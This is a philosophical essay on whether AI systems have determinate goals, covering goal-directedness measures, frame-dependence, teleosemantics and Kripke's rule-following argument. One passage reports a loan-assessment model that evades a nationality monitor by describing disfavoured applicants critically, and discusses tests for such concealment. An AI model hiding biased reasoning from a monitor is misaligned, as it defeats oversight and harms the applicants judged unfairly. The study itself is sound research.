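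The measure also cannot always distinguish ends from means. If an agent's choices affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent will score at least as highly for some utility function over tomorrow's events as for any over next week's. MacDermott and colleagues consider this useful because researchers do not have to look far into the future for signs that a system is pursuing something. But a high score for reaching the cheese therefore does not show whether the mouse wants to reach it or to eat it.

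Most importantly, someone has to choose which variables the utility function may depend on. If these include the system's own actions, every system that does not act at random gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. A language model, for example, would count as perfectly directed at producing the text it produces. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as a measure of the evidence for goals that a set of variables provides, and add that a system may have goals even without such evidence.

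### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". Their first example is a maze with no cheese in it. Every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese cannot do better than one wandering about. They take this to show that the measure is too permissive, because it would count any agent as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

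MacDermott and colleagues had proved, however, that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in the empty maze, so all behaviours there are equally directed at cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of them shows any sign of being directed at cheese. Testing whether the mouse has that goal requires a maze with cheese in it. Behaviour in one setting can fail to show what a system is disposed to do in another. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes a similar point about a card player who loses with bad cards but would probably have won with others.

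In a variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models the situation, because its choices lead to different states, though all have the same utility. The formula gives a clearer answer than they allow, because if every option has the same expected utility, the predicted policy is random at every level of competence and the score is zero. The score can be above zero only for a different utility function, such as one that values entering the hole from the left.

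The next problem is how finely to specify a goal. If one description of a goal consists of n propositions and another adds one more, what makes it true that a system has the first goal and not the second? For example, does a mouse want cheese, mozzarella, or one brand of mozzarella? Would legal ownership of the cheese satisfy it? If the mouse takes any brand equally readily, it wants cheese of no particular brand, so its goal is determinate even though it is unspecific.

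Other questions may have no answer, but this need not matter much. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office and says that he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. He still definitely believes that it is at home, and one could predict from this where he will go to fetch it. Similarly, a mouse might definitely want cheese even if there were no fact about whether it wanted to own it legally.

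Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that goals lie partly outside the agent. Besides the mouse that is aware only of searching for something yellow, they describe a therapist who tells a client that she is looking for recognition, and an astronomer who tells an astronaut that her destination, the Evening Star, is Venus. The therapist's remark may well be about something inside the client that she has not noticed. The astronaut is a better example, because which planet she is heading for depends on facts outside her. But those facts are objective, and anyone could confirm with a telescope that the planet is Venus. If goals are partly external, measuring them has to include the agent's surroundings, but that does not make the measurement subjective.

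Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion would have support if having a goal meant only that it is useful to describe the system as having it. Several descriptions could then be valid at once, each in the context where it predicts well, and a measurement would show how well a system fits a modelling framework rather than any underlying property of the system. Their further claim that people who look for intentional behaviour will find it is too strong, because a randomly moving mouse scores zero for the goal of reaching cheese, whatever the experimenter hopes. Given the variables and the permitted utility functions, everyone who calculates correctly gets the same number. Part of the objection still stands, because somebody had to choose the variables and functions, and different choices can give different answers.

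Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of brain cells in mice which suggests that the animals learn their progress through a task without having to represent the goal itself. This is a reason to doubt that researchers will find a goal by searching for one inner state. It is not a problem for interpretationists, who do not require such a state. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents, partly because the standard models assume a single agent whose surroundings do not respond to it.

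### An interpretation without an interpreter

A goal can be relative to an interpretation without depending on an interpreter. The line that best fits a set of points is a kind of interpretation of them. Given a rule for measuring fit, the points determine the line, even if nobody ever draws it. Similarly, Davidson's interpreter is an ideal figure who knows everything relevant. No such person exists, so a speaker's beliefs can hardly depend on the interpreter's existence.

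If the mouse's goal is whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour would assign, then two duplicates of the mouse want the same thing, even if one runs in a laboratory full of observers and the other in a locked room that everyone has forgotten. An interpretationist of this sort agrees with those who think that a system's internals fix its objective, or its internals and physical surroundings if the best interpretation has to mention the cheese. Only someone who holds that an actual interpreter is necessary would say that the forgotten mouse has no objective. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a distinction between the view that being interpretable constitutes having beliefs and the weaker view that the two always go together, but neither view requires an interpreter to exist.

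The reply is harder to defend if "best" means "most useful", because usefulness varies with the user. A person needs to think of the chess program as wanting to win in order to predict its moves, since she cannot calculate millions of activations. A being that could calculate them effortlessly would predict every move without mentioning winning, so it would have no use for the intentional stance. If the program's goal depended on how useful the stance was to the observer, the program would have a goal when a person watched it but not when that being did.

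A measure like MacDermott and colleagues' avoids this by comparing predictions with chance, which is the same for every observer. But it no longer enforces Dennett's condition that beliefs and desires must explain more than the design stance does. A table that lists the right move for every square scores as highly as a mouse that plans its route. An earlier measure by Orseau and colleagues instead compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is "just a device". This is closer to Dennett's condition, but whoever sets up the comparison must assume beforehand how probable each kind of goal is, so the answer again depends partly on that person.

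### When interpretations tie

Some ties between interpretations are only apparent, such as those between utility functions that differ only in scale. Others exist only because the evidence is limited. For example, "wants to help the user" and "wants the user's approval" predict different behaviour when the user is about to approve of something harmful. An interpretationist who counts everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise, does not regard these two interpretations as tied.

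A more troublesome kind of indeterminacy arises because the quality of an interpretation depends on more than fit. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 95 per cent of the time when the cheese is on the right and 65 per cent of the time when it is on the left. Overall, the mouse still moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so it still scores 0.19 for wanting cheese. It scores 0.27 for a utility function that values cheese on the right more than cheese on the left. This function fits better, but a sensible observer might prefer to say that the mouse wants cheese and is careless, or that it sees poorly on its left side. Poor eyesight would explain the difference by the mouse's beliefs.

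If fit were all that mattered, a more detailed utility function would never do worse than a simpler one. MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure needs some way to exclude functions tailored to a system's exact behaviour, whether by restricting the variables or by penalising complexity. The mouse's behaviour does not determine how large the penalty should be. With either a small or a large penalty, the best interpretation is that the mouse wants cheese, but only with a small one does it include a preference for cheese on the right.

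That suggests treating ties by saying that a system definitely has the objectives that all the best interpretations assign to it, and that there is no fact about the rest. Its objectives would then be determinate only in outline. This is acceptable if the interpretations differ over whether the system seeks cheese or undetached cheese parts, but less so if they differ over whether it would deceive its overseers. That second difference would show in some possible behaviour, though, so interpretations based on a full account of what the system would do should rarely disagree about it.

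Another way to break ties is to follow Lewis and let the interpreter examine the system's internals. Examining the mouse's network might show that it processes the left half of the image badly, which would favour poor sight as the explanation. Behaviour alone would then no longer settle the system's objectives, but they still would not depend on other agents.

A system's objectives would depend on other agents if an actual interpreter broke the tie between equally good interpretations. Suppose a system wants A rather than B because the people who work with it all treat it as wanting A. An exact duplicate that people treated as wanting B would then have a different objective. But it is hard to see why people's opinion should settle the matter when every fact about the system's behaviour and internals fits B equally well. Usually it would be more accurate to say that they had chosen a convenient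 description. If the way they treat the system changes its behaviour, the dependence is causal and the two interpretations no longer fit equally well. Davidson held that thought requires other people for a further reason, which concerns how a creature's beliefs come to be about particular objects.

### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even whether a system is an agent depends on choices about how to measure it. It uses a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. A reference frame is a set of choices about how to apply these four conditions, and the paper claims that we can measure a system's agency only relative to one.

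They support the claim one condition at a time. Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a neural network around the whole system, including its random number generator, or only around the last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one includes in the causal model. Adaptation is also relative, because a policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive in one sense, though the rule it follows never changes.

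Abel and colleagues' main example of a goal is that of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We can describe the thermostat as having the goal of doing so, just as we can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires an extra principle, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of that principle arbitrary.

Abel and colleagues' examples show that different frames can give different verdicts, but not that the frames are equally good. Suppose an engineer rewires the heating so that the signal for 20 degrees now produces 25. A working thermostat that senses the temperature will correct for this, while the broken one will carry on as before. We can therefore distinguish the two devices by requiring a goal to predict this kind of correction. This requirement makes sense because people attribute goals largely to anticipate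 what a system will do when circumstances change. Abel and colleagues also raise the possibility of choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power. If such a standard can be justified, the choice is not arbitrary. They leave that question for later work, along with a formal definition of frames and a proof of the main claim.

Frame-dependence also does not make agency depend on other agents. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts whether or not anyone observes them. A frame in Abel and colleagues' sense is a set of definitions that anyone can apply to any system. Under any given frame, two duplicates in the same surroundings are classified the same way. Two people who disagree because they use different frames can both be right, and they can discover this by stating their definitions.

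### What a language model wants

Frankish observes in *What are large language models doing?* (2024) that if people produced the replies that language models do, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative answers and believed their words did so. For an interpretationist, the question is whether this explanation, or a better one, also fits everything else a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this question open in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026).

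The evidence they find most striking comes from coding agents. These split a large task into smaller ones, write and debug code in several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the current state of the code. Simpler evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. One version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had already played the responder, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned in one role to the other.

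Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. An agent's goals come from its user's prompt, each session starts afresh, and its behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from different stages of training and different instructions. The first is a weak objection for an interpretationist. An employee may draw up a budget only because her manager told her to, but finishing it is still her goal while she works on it, and we can use it to predict what she will do. The mix of influences is a more serious objection, because if no single set of desires explains an agent's choices, there may be no best interpretation.

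They regard instability as potentially the greatest threat. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the pursuit of a single goal. One possible answer is that every session involves a different agent. The agent in a chess session would then have the goal of winning, but not the goal of writing a poem for another user. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly identifies the entity a user talks to with a thread of conversation, rather than with the model or the hardware.

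On this view, differences between sessions are not evidence against determinate objectives. But a short conversation contains very little behaviour. To identify the goals of the agent in that conversation, an interpreter has to consider how it would have continued if the user had written something else, and some of those continuations may change the agent's apparent goals again.

The other answer Goldstein and Levinstein consider is that the instability is superficial. A model might always want to please its user but say different things to different people. This may explain too much, because almost any reply could be an attempt to please someone. Testing it would require cases in which what would please the user differs from what the user asked for.

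Chalmers calls the attitudes of these conversational agents quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines them as interpretationists define belief and desire, but stipulates this definition rather than offering it as a theory of real belief. People can then discuss what a model quasi-wants without first deciding whether it has a mind. The problem of ties remains, because a quasi-desire also depends on which interpretation is best.

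Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why finding that interpretation is harder for language models than for animals. An observer who knows two of a creature's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. The observer can reasonably guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and so can work out its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain. Its beliefs also change easily with the context, and it readily plays a part when given a description of a situation. In ordinary conversation, what it says is not even clearly different from what it does, so an observer cannot catch it acting against its words.

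Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries it wrote. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, so the monitor did not catch the bias. It may have wanted to conceal its reasons and believed that critical wording would do so. Or it may have acquired a habit of writing critically about certain people, with no aim concerning the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but that only further investigation could confirm this.

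Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. If the loan model stopped using critical language once it learned that nobody was checking for mentions of nationality, that would be evidence of concealment, whereas continuing would be evidence of habit. The uncertainty between these two explanations is underdetermination, which more evidence can reduce. Smith and colleagues raise indeterminacy only as a limit on how exact the answer can be, since several similar sets of beliefs and goals might predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters.

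Evidence that a model's preferences are coherent needs the same care. If its choices between pairs of outcomes fitted a single set of scores, as the maze agents' choices between coloured shapes largely did, that would be evidence of a stable set of desires. It would be much weaker evidence if the scores changed whenever the experimenter reworded the question. Even then, the change would not show that the model had no preferences, because it might have understood the reworded question differently. To tell, the experimenter would have to find out what the model took each question to mean, which again requires assigning beliefs and desires together.

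## Whether training history gives a goal its content

An interpreter works from what a system does, would do or contains. Supporters of teleosemantics think the system's past matters too. In their view, what an inner state represents depends on the function for which that state, or the mechanism behind it, was selected. Two identical systems could then have different goals because they were trained differently.

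### Functions and mistakes

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals' ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that supporters of teleosemantics usually understand functions in this historical way, and that several count learning as a kind of selection.

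Functions explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose seeing a cat puts Joan's brain into a certain state, and one evening a small fox does too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "a cat or a small fox", and Joan would be right. But if its function is to respond to cats, it represents a cat even when a fox causes it, so Joan has made a mistake.

The philosopher David Papineau applies the idea to desires, holding that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. Natural selection might have favoured hunger because it made our ancestors eat, and learning might favour a newer desire because acting on it brought a reward. Critics point out that some desires, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, have no such past. Papineau could reply that the concepts in the new desire got their contents from their part in older desires.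 Anyone who applied his theory to a language model would need the same reply whenever a user asked for something that never came up in training.

### The toad and the fly

The standard test case is a frog or toad catching flies. A toad shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Suppose an experimenter rolls a pellet past it and it snaps. The toad has made a mistake if the state in its brain represents flies or food, but not if the state represents small, dark, moving things. As in Fodor's puzzle about the frog, selection cannot have favoured snapping at flies over snapping at small, dark, moving things if the two always went together.

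Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first versions of teleosemantics, looks at the part of the animal that uses the state. The toad's visual system produces the state, and its tongue responds to it. This arrangement lasted because it fed the toad's ancestors, and it could feed them in the usual way only if there was food where the tongue went. So the state represents food, and a toad that snaps at a pellet is mistaken.

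Karen Neander derives a state's content from the system that produces it. Selection can favour a visual system for responding to some feature only if the system does respond to it. A toad's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but cannot detect nourishment, so on her theory the state represents something small, dark and moving. A toad that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet is therefore right about it, while a brain-damaged toad that snaps at the experimenter's hand is wrong.

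Both theories avoid Fodor's tie, because two features that always occur together can still play different causal roles in an animal's history. But the theories disagree about which role determines content, and the toad's history contains both. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that no existing account solves the problem, and proposes another. Dennett thought that indeterminacy in such cases was harmless.

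The disagreement matters more in the philosopher Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some kimu able to see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents the absence of predators. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this consequence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a defence of it, that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. That is true, but avoiding predators does not seem to be the kimu's own reason for climbing.

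### Training as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough for teleosemantics to apply to language models. Natural selection preserves traits that help organisms reproduce, and training preserves weights that reduce the loss, a number that measures a model's errors. The function of a set of weights is then its role in reducing the loss. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant because both processes create a standard of success and failure. Natural selection also works on a population, while training usually changes a single network, but supporters of teleosemantics who count learning within one brain as selection have already accepted that difference.

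A function is not yet a goal, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but does not want to pump it. *Machine learning, functions and goals* argues that the kind of training makes the difference. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to, so it produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. The paper counts these systems as agents, but not those that have only learned to match correct answers (supervised learning). Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, similarly objects that teleosemantics explains which content a state has but presupposes a system already organised to use states as representations. Training history therefore determines, at most, which goal a network has, given that it has one.

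Language models raise a further difficulty because their early training rewards them only for predicting text, while a goal such as curing a patient concerns something outside the text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can help a model predict words, as when a grasp of physics helps it continue a physics textbook. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes this possibility seriously. A model's internal states may mirror the relations between colours or cities, but Williams counts this as evidence of representation only if the model uses the match in a way that explains its success.

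### A reward that always goes with something else

The mouse has the toad's problem, because all the cheese in its training mazes is yellow. If we ask what had to be there for the mouse to score, as Millikan would, the answer is cheese. If we ask what its network responds to, as Neander would, the answer is a yellow wedge in the image. (Her theory is about perception, so one could combine the two and say that the mouse sees a yellow wedge and wants cheese.)

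The first answer would rule out almost all goal misgeneralisation by definition, because whatever a system pursued after training would count as a mistaken way of pursuing what earned the reward. The CoinRun agent scored in training because it touched the coin, so its goal would be the coin, and when it ran past the coin to the end of the level it would have been pursuing the coin badly. The kimu's red flag raises the same problem. Assuming that the agent was trying to go right would better predict where it would run next.

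Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever describe a similar case in *Making AI Intelligible*. A programmer trains a system to predict which loans borrowers will fail to repay. She then penalises each mistake according to how much money it loses, and the system's predictions of default get worse. But if the system now detects costly defaults, it is not making more mistakes. So far, the training history seems to settle what counts as an error. Finally, she scores the system only on the bank's overall financial health, and it does very well, but nobody knows what it is detecting.

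One could say that the system looks for loans that will improve the bank's health. Cappelen and Dever imagine a human adviser who gives that answer when asked for his method. We would think he was holding something back, because he must look for some other property of the applications, and the bank's health is why he looks for it. Their distinction between what the adviser looks for and why he looks for it seems right for goals as well. The coin explains why training strengthened the agent's habit of running right, but it does not follow that the agent's goal was to get the coin.

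Cappelen and Dever also note that two systems trained on the same data can classify new cases differently, because training is partly random. If the reward alone fixed the content of their states, both systems would be looking for the same thing and at least one would be making errors. It is at least as natural to say that they learned to look for different things.

Even when it is clear what earned the reward, the goal could be any of several successive effects. The mouse reached the cheese, which scored a point, which strengthened the connections that had brought it there. Papineau faces the same difficulty with hunger, which leads to eating, then nourishment, and finally more offspring. He answers that a desire is for the most immediate effect that belongs to the desire itself, at the level where an analysis of the organism treats the desire as a single part. Hunger would then be a desire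 for eating rather than offspring, and the mouse's goal would presumably be cheese rather than points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial whether this answer fully works.

### Whether the designer's intention can break the tie

Unlike toads, AI systems have designers, so if the engineers wanted a mouse that finds cheese, perhaps cheese is the mouse's goal. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* applies this idea to language, arguing that a language model's sentences can be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true answers and succeeded. A thermostat likewise displays a true temperature even though it has no intentions of its own.

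Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: the designer's intention, whatever corresponds to survival for the system, and the goal of the system and its human users taken together. They do not choose between these, but suggest preferring whichever would give interpreters the most knowledge. The three can conflict. A company might design a chatbot to give accurate advice but keep it running because people enjoy talking to it, while a particular user and the chatbot are trying to finish a tax return.

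The designer's intention can settle what a system is for, and so whether it has failed, but it is a poor guide to what the system pursues. The designers of CoinRun's training meant the agent to get the coin, and a breeder may mean a dog to guard the house when all it wants is to play with visitors. Intentions also have gaps. If the engineers never considered whether white cheese should count, their intention does not settle the question. If the designer is itself an AI system, as Cappelen and Dever say sometimes happens, we would first have to settle what that system intended.

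### Swampman

Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, particles there form an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy. But he has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that his states have no functions and that he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this incredible. In an informal survey reported in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, this case was the most important reason that philosophers who want a scientific account of the mind had for not accepting teleosemantics.

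Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, although nothing without that composition would be water. Similarly, we can imagine Swampman having desires, but if desires are by nature products of selection, he has none. Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have desires, because his theory concerns what desires are in the actual world. Critics answer that a theory of what desires really are cannot allow even a possible exception.

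*Rethinking Biological Functions* rejects the historical account of functions. It objects that, on this account, a new trait that helps bacteria survive has no function until selection has acted on it for generations, and that a newly invented gadget has no evolutionary history to give it one. It favours explaining a function as a contribution to a goal. This helps with hearts, which contribute to survival, but it is less useful for working out an AI system's goal, because the explanation has to start from a goal.

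The nearest AI case is a random-number generator that happens to output the trained mouse's weights. An ordinary copy of the file is different, since somebody made it from the original. On the historical view, the accidental mouse runs to the cheese every time but does not want it. This is hard to accept if an objective is just what behaviour is directed at, because the accidental mouse will change its route when the cheese moves. But it may lack a standard that would make running elsewhere a malfunction.

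Nicholas Shea, another supporter of teleosemantics, takes a middle position. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), he accepts that a Swampman would have no settled content at first but could acquire it through learning, design or stabilisation. Shea thinks a state can be stabilised by having contributed to the system's own survival. The accidental mouse might therefore acquire a goal, with no change to its weights or behaviour, once developers had kept its file for a while because it was good at finding cheese.

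### Identical weights from two training runs

Two training runs can produce identical weights, and not by coincidence. Suppose one program awards a point for reaching cheese and another for reaching something yellow. All the cheese in the mazes is yellow, and nothing else in them is yellow. Both runs start with the same weights and use the same mazes and random draws. The two programs give the same scores at every step, so both runs make the same adjustments and end with the same network.

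On a theory like Millikan's, the first mouse wants cheese and the second wants yellow things, because different facts explained their success. On a theory like Neander's, their states have the same content because both networks respond to the same visible features. No experiment on the mice could decide between the theories, because both mice would make the same choice if offered a white cheese and a yellow brick. On Millikan's theory, that choice would be a mistake for one of them. The supposed difference in goals would explain how each mouse came to be as it is, but not its later behavior.

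Now suppose both teams use the same program, which awards a point for touching object 7. One team wants a mouse that finds cheese, and the other wants one that finds yellow things. The two training processes are now identical, so if the mice still have different goals, it can only be because their designers had different purposes.

These comparisons separate two ways other people might help determine a system's goal. In the first, people set up the process that selects the weights, but a process without people could play the same role. A real mouse in a barn learns to look for cheese because cheese feeds it, and nobody has to decide to reward it. On the historical view, this past is part of what makes the mouse's goal what it is, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. The goal then depends constitutively on a history of selection, but that history need not involve other agents.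 Only in the second way does the goal depend on other agents as such, because the designers' purposes define the system's function and no natural process could take their place.

Teleosemantics was meant to explain how anything comes to represent anything, so it cannot assume that purposes already exist. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore requires the selecting process to be non-intentional. Training is a hard case because people choose the reward, but an automatic calculation then adjusts the weights. Training qualifies if what matters is which weights the process strengthened and why. If the choice of reward disqualifies it, an AI system's goals would get their content from its designers' minds, and the theory would explain only the designers' goals.

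### Whether a borrowed purpose is the system's own

The obvious objection is that a thing need not itself have the purpose someone gives it. A printer is for printing, but it does not want to print. Parents might have a child so that someone will take over the farm, but the child may have no interest in farming. Wu's account of representation similarly requires a mistake to be a failure within the system's own organisation, not merely a mismatch that an observer notices.

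One reply is that every goal comes from somewhere. Evolution and upbringing gave people most of their desires, and the desires are still theirs. This is a good answer if designers only cause a system to have its goal. A child whose parents taught her to love farming really does want to farm. But she wants to because of how the teaching changed her. If it had failed, her parents' hopes would not have made farming her goal.

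Another reply, which Shea allows, is that designed functions are enough for representation. A map made to show a coastline represents the coastline even if nobody ever uses it. A designed function may also be all we need to call a thermostat's display true or false. But goals are also meant to explain what a system does, and a designer's purpose can explain that only through its effects on the system. If training has made the system pursue what its designer wanted, those effects already explain the behaviour. If it has not, as in CoinRun, the designer's purpose explains why people call the result a failure but does not help to predict where the agent will run.

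## Whether having a goal requires a community

Besides its designers, an AI system's users, the people who correct it and the people who wrote the text it learned from might help to determine its goals. They all share ways of using words and of judging whether someone has followed an instruction. Several philosophers have argued that without other people, nobody could mean anything or think about anything in particular. If these philosophers are right, and if the point also applies to goals, then a mouse controlled by a neural network, alone in a maze, has no definite objective, however closely we inspect the network.

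### Plus and quus

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops remarks by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called quus:

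x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If the sceptic is right, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as she did before. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and it is hard to say which. The sceptic lets the woman consult every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, with a perfect memory, so if she still cannot find the fact, it does not exist. The fact has to distinguish addition from all its rivals, for every pair of numbers. On Kripke's view, it also has to show why she ought to answer 125, not merely that she does.

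She might say she learned a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "count". A mental image or a feeling of understanding doesn't settle which function she meant, since she could have the same image or feeling with either one.

A more promising answer is that she was disposed to say 125, even before anyone asked. Kripke has three objections. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those. Second, dispositions include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if her dispositions fixed what she meant, 28 would be correct. Third, being disposed to give an answer does not make it the answer she should give.

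Kripke also considers a machine that embodies the addition function. Any real machine is finite and can break down, and he argues that which outputs count as malfunctions depends on what its designer meant it to compute. The machine therefore cannot determine what the designer meant.

### The sceptical solution

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a speaker settles what she means, and tries to show that people can live with this. He asks when people may say "Jones means addition by 'plus'" and what use it is to them, rather than what would make it true. They may say it if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple sums, and if his wrong answers look like slips in a familiar procedure. The practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. If a learner gives bizarre answers, other people correct him, and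 if he does not improve, they stop describing him as adding. A person considered in isolation has no such check, so whatever seems right to him will be right, which Wittgenstein took to mean that we cannot speak of "right" here.

On the usual reading of Kripke, sentences about meaning do not state facts, so the community does not supply the fact that the sceptic could not find in the individual. The corresponding view of AI would be that nothing fixes a system's objective, although people have good reasons to talk as if something did. Other philosophers think there are facts about meaning and that these facts are partly social. Some hold that a speaker must mean what the members of some community mean. Others, including Claudine Verheggen, hold that a speaker need only have used some of her words to communicate with somebody.

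### From meaning a rule to pursuing an end

An outcome can satisfy a desire or a plan, just as an answer can accord with a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" He may be planning to write a fugue, or he may have a plan that calls for a fugue before a certain date and a novel after that date.

A sceptic could say the same of the mouse. Let "queese" be cheese until the end of 2040 and soap from then on. The argument about goals would run as follows:

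1. If the mouse is pursuing cheese and not queese, some fact makes this so.
2. That fact must rule out every rival goal that differs only in situations the mouse has not met, and it must allow for the mouse to fail.
3. The mouse's past runs fit both goals.
4. Its dispositions do not decide between them, because they are finite and include its mistakes.
5. No inner state decides between them, because a state that could stand for cheese could also stand for queese.
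6. So no fact about the mouse alone settles which goal it has.
7. So if it has a definite goal at all, it has one only by the standards of a community.

The second premise changes most when we move from rules to ends. If the woman writes 5, nothing in the sum itself stops her, and she may never find out that anything is wrong. If the mouse takes a wrong turn, it has not reached the cheese, and it will usually turn round and try another way. Its failure makes a difference to what it does next, without anybody there to mark its work. Kripke's demand for a fact about what one ought to do also lapses. A thermostat can have a goal in the minimal sense, and it breaks no obligation when the room stays cold. (Philosophers disagree about whether even the meanings of words involve obligations.)

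The fifth premise is also weaker for goals. A written instruction needs a reader, who might interpret it in an unexpected way. A network doesn't have to interpret its own activations, because the weights determine how they affect the next layer. John McDowell makes a related point about people, arguing that Kripke's problem arises only if we assume that understanding a word always involves interpreting it. There may still be a question about what an activation represents.

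### Better accounts of dispositions

Simon Blackburn objects that ordinary dispositions are not finite in the way Kripke suggests. A fragile glass would break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although we could never get it there. Perhaps the woman would likewise give the sum of two enormous numbers if her disposition could operate on them. Paul Boghossian replies that the cases differ. The glass would be the same kind of glass on Alpha Centauri, but the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, which hardly shows that she has that ability now.

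The difficulty about finite dispositions mostly disappears for the mouse. Its network takes pictures of a fixed size, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and the weights determine how it responds to each. If the pictures do not show the date and nobody retrains the network, the mouse will run to the cheese in 2041 just as it does now.

A determined sceptic will say that the mouse is then making a mistake, because it is really after soap. This reply relies on error, which is the harder problem for dispositional accounts. Jared Warren suggests that what a speaker means depends on how she stably responds in normal conditions, when she is not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she might answer with sums in all these conditions and still be wrong, because she means some other function. To rule this out, the description of normal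 conditions would apparently have to include that she means addition.

More evidence is available in the case of goals. Suppose that in 2041 the mouse passes the soap without slowing down, stops at the cheese, and goes around any obstacle we put in front of the cheese. To call this a failed search for soap, we would have to posit a failure that the mouse never corrects in any maze. We can describe the mouse this way, but the description doesn't help explain its behavior.

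The problem of error can be more troublesome in real networks. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that models trained to add are almost perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. They examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse. We could say that such a model is trying to add and fails when the numbers are long, or that it computes something else that matches addition on short numbers.

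Barman and colleagues compare the training data to the woman's past sums. They conclude that success on a finite set of test questions, even unusual ones, does not establish that a model has learned a rule. They recommend testing whether it can form a general function from one problem and apply it to another. One of their tests used 214 pairs of arithmetic word problems, in which the second problem had the same structure as the first but a different story and quantities.

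This is good advice about evaluation, but the collapse does not support Kripke's sceptic. The sceptic's rival functions fit everything a person does or would do, whereas these models observably diverge from addition at a certain length. It remains open whether to call their answers beyond that length mistakes, and further tests could help us decide. If a model found and corrected its slips when it checked its work, we would have more reason to say that it was trying to add than if it repeated them.

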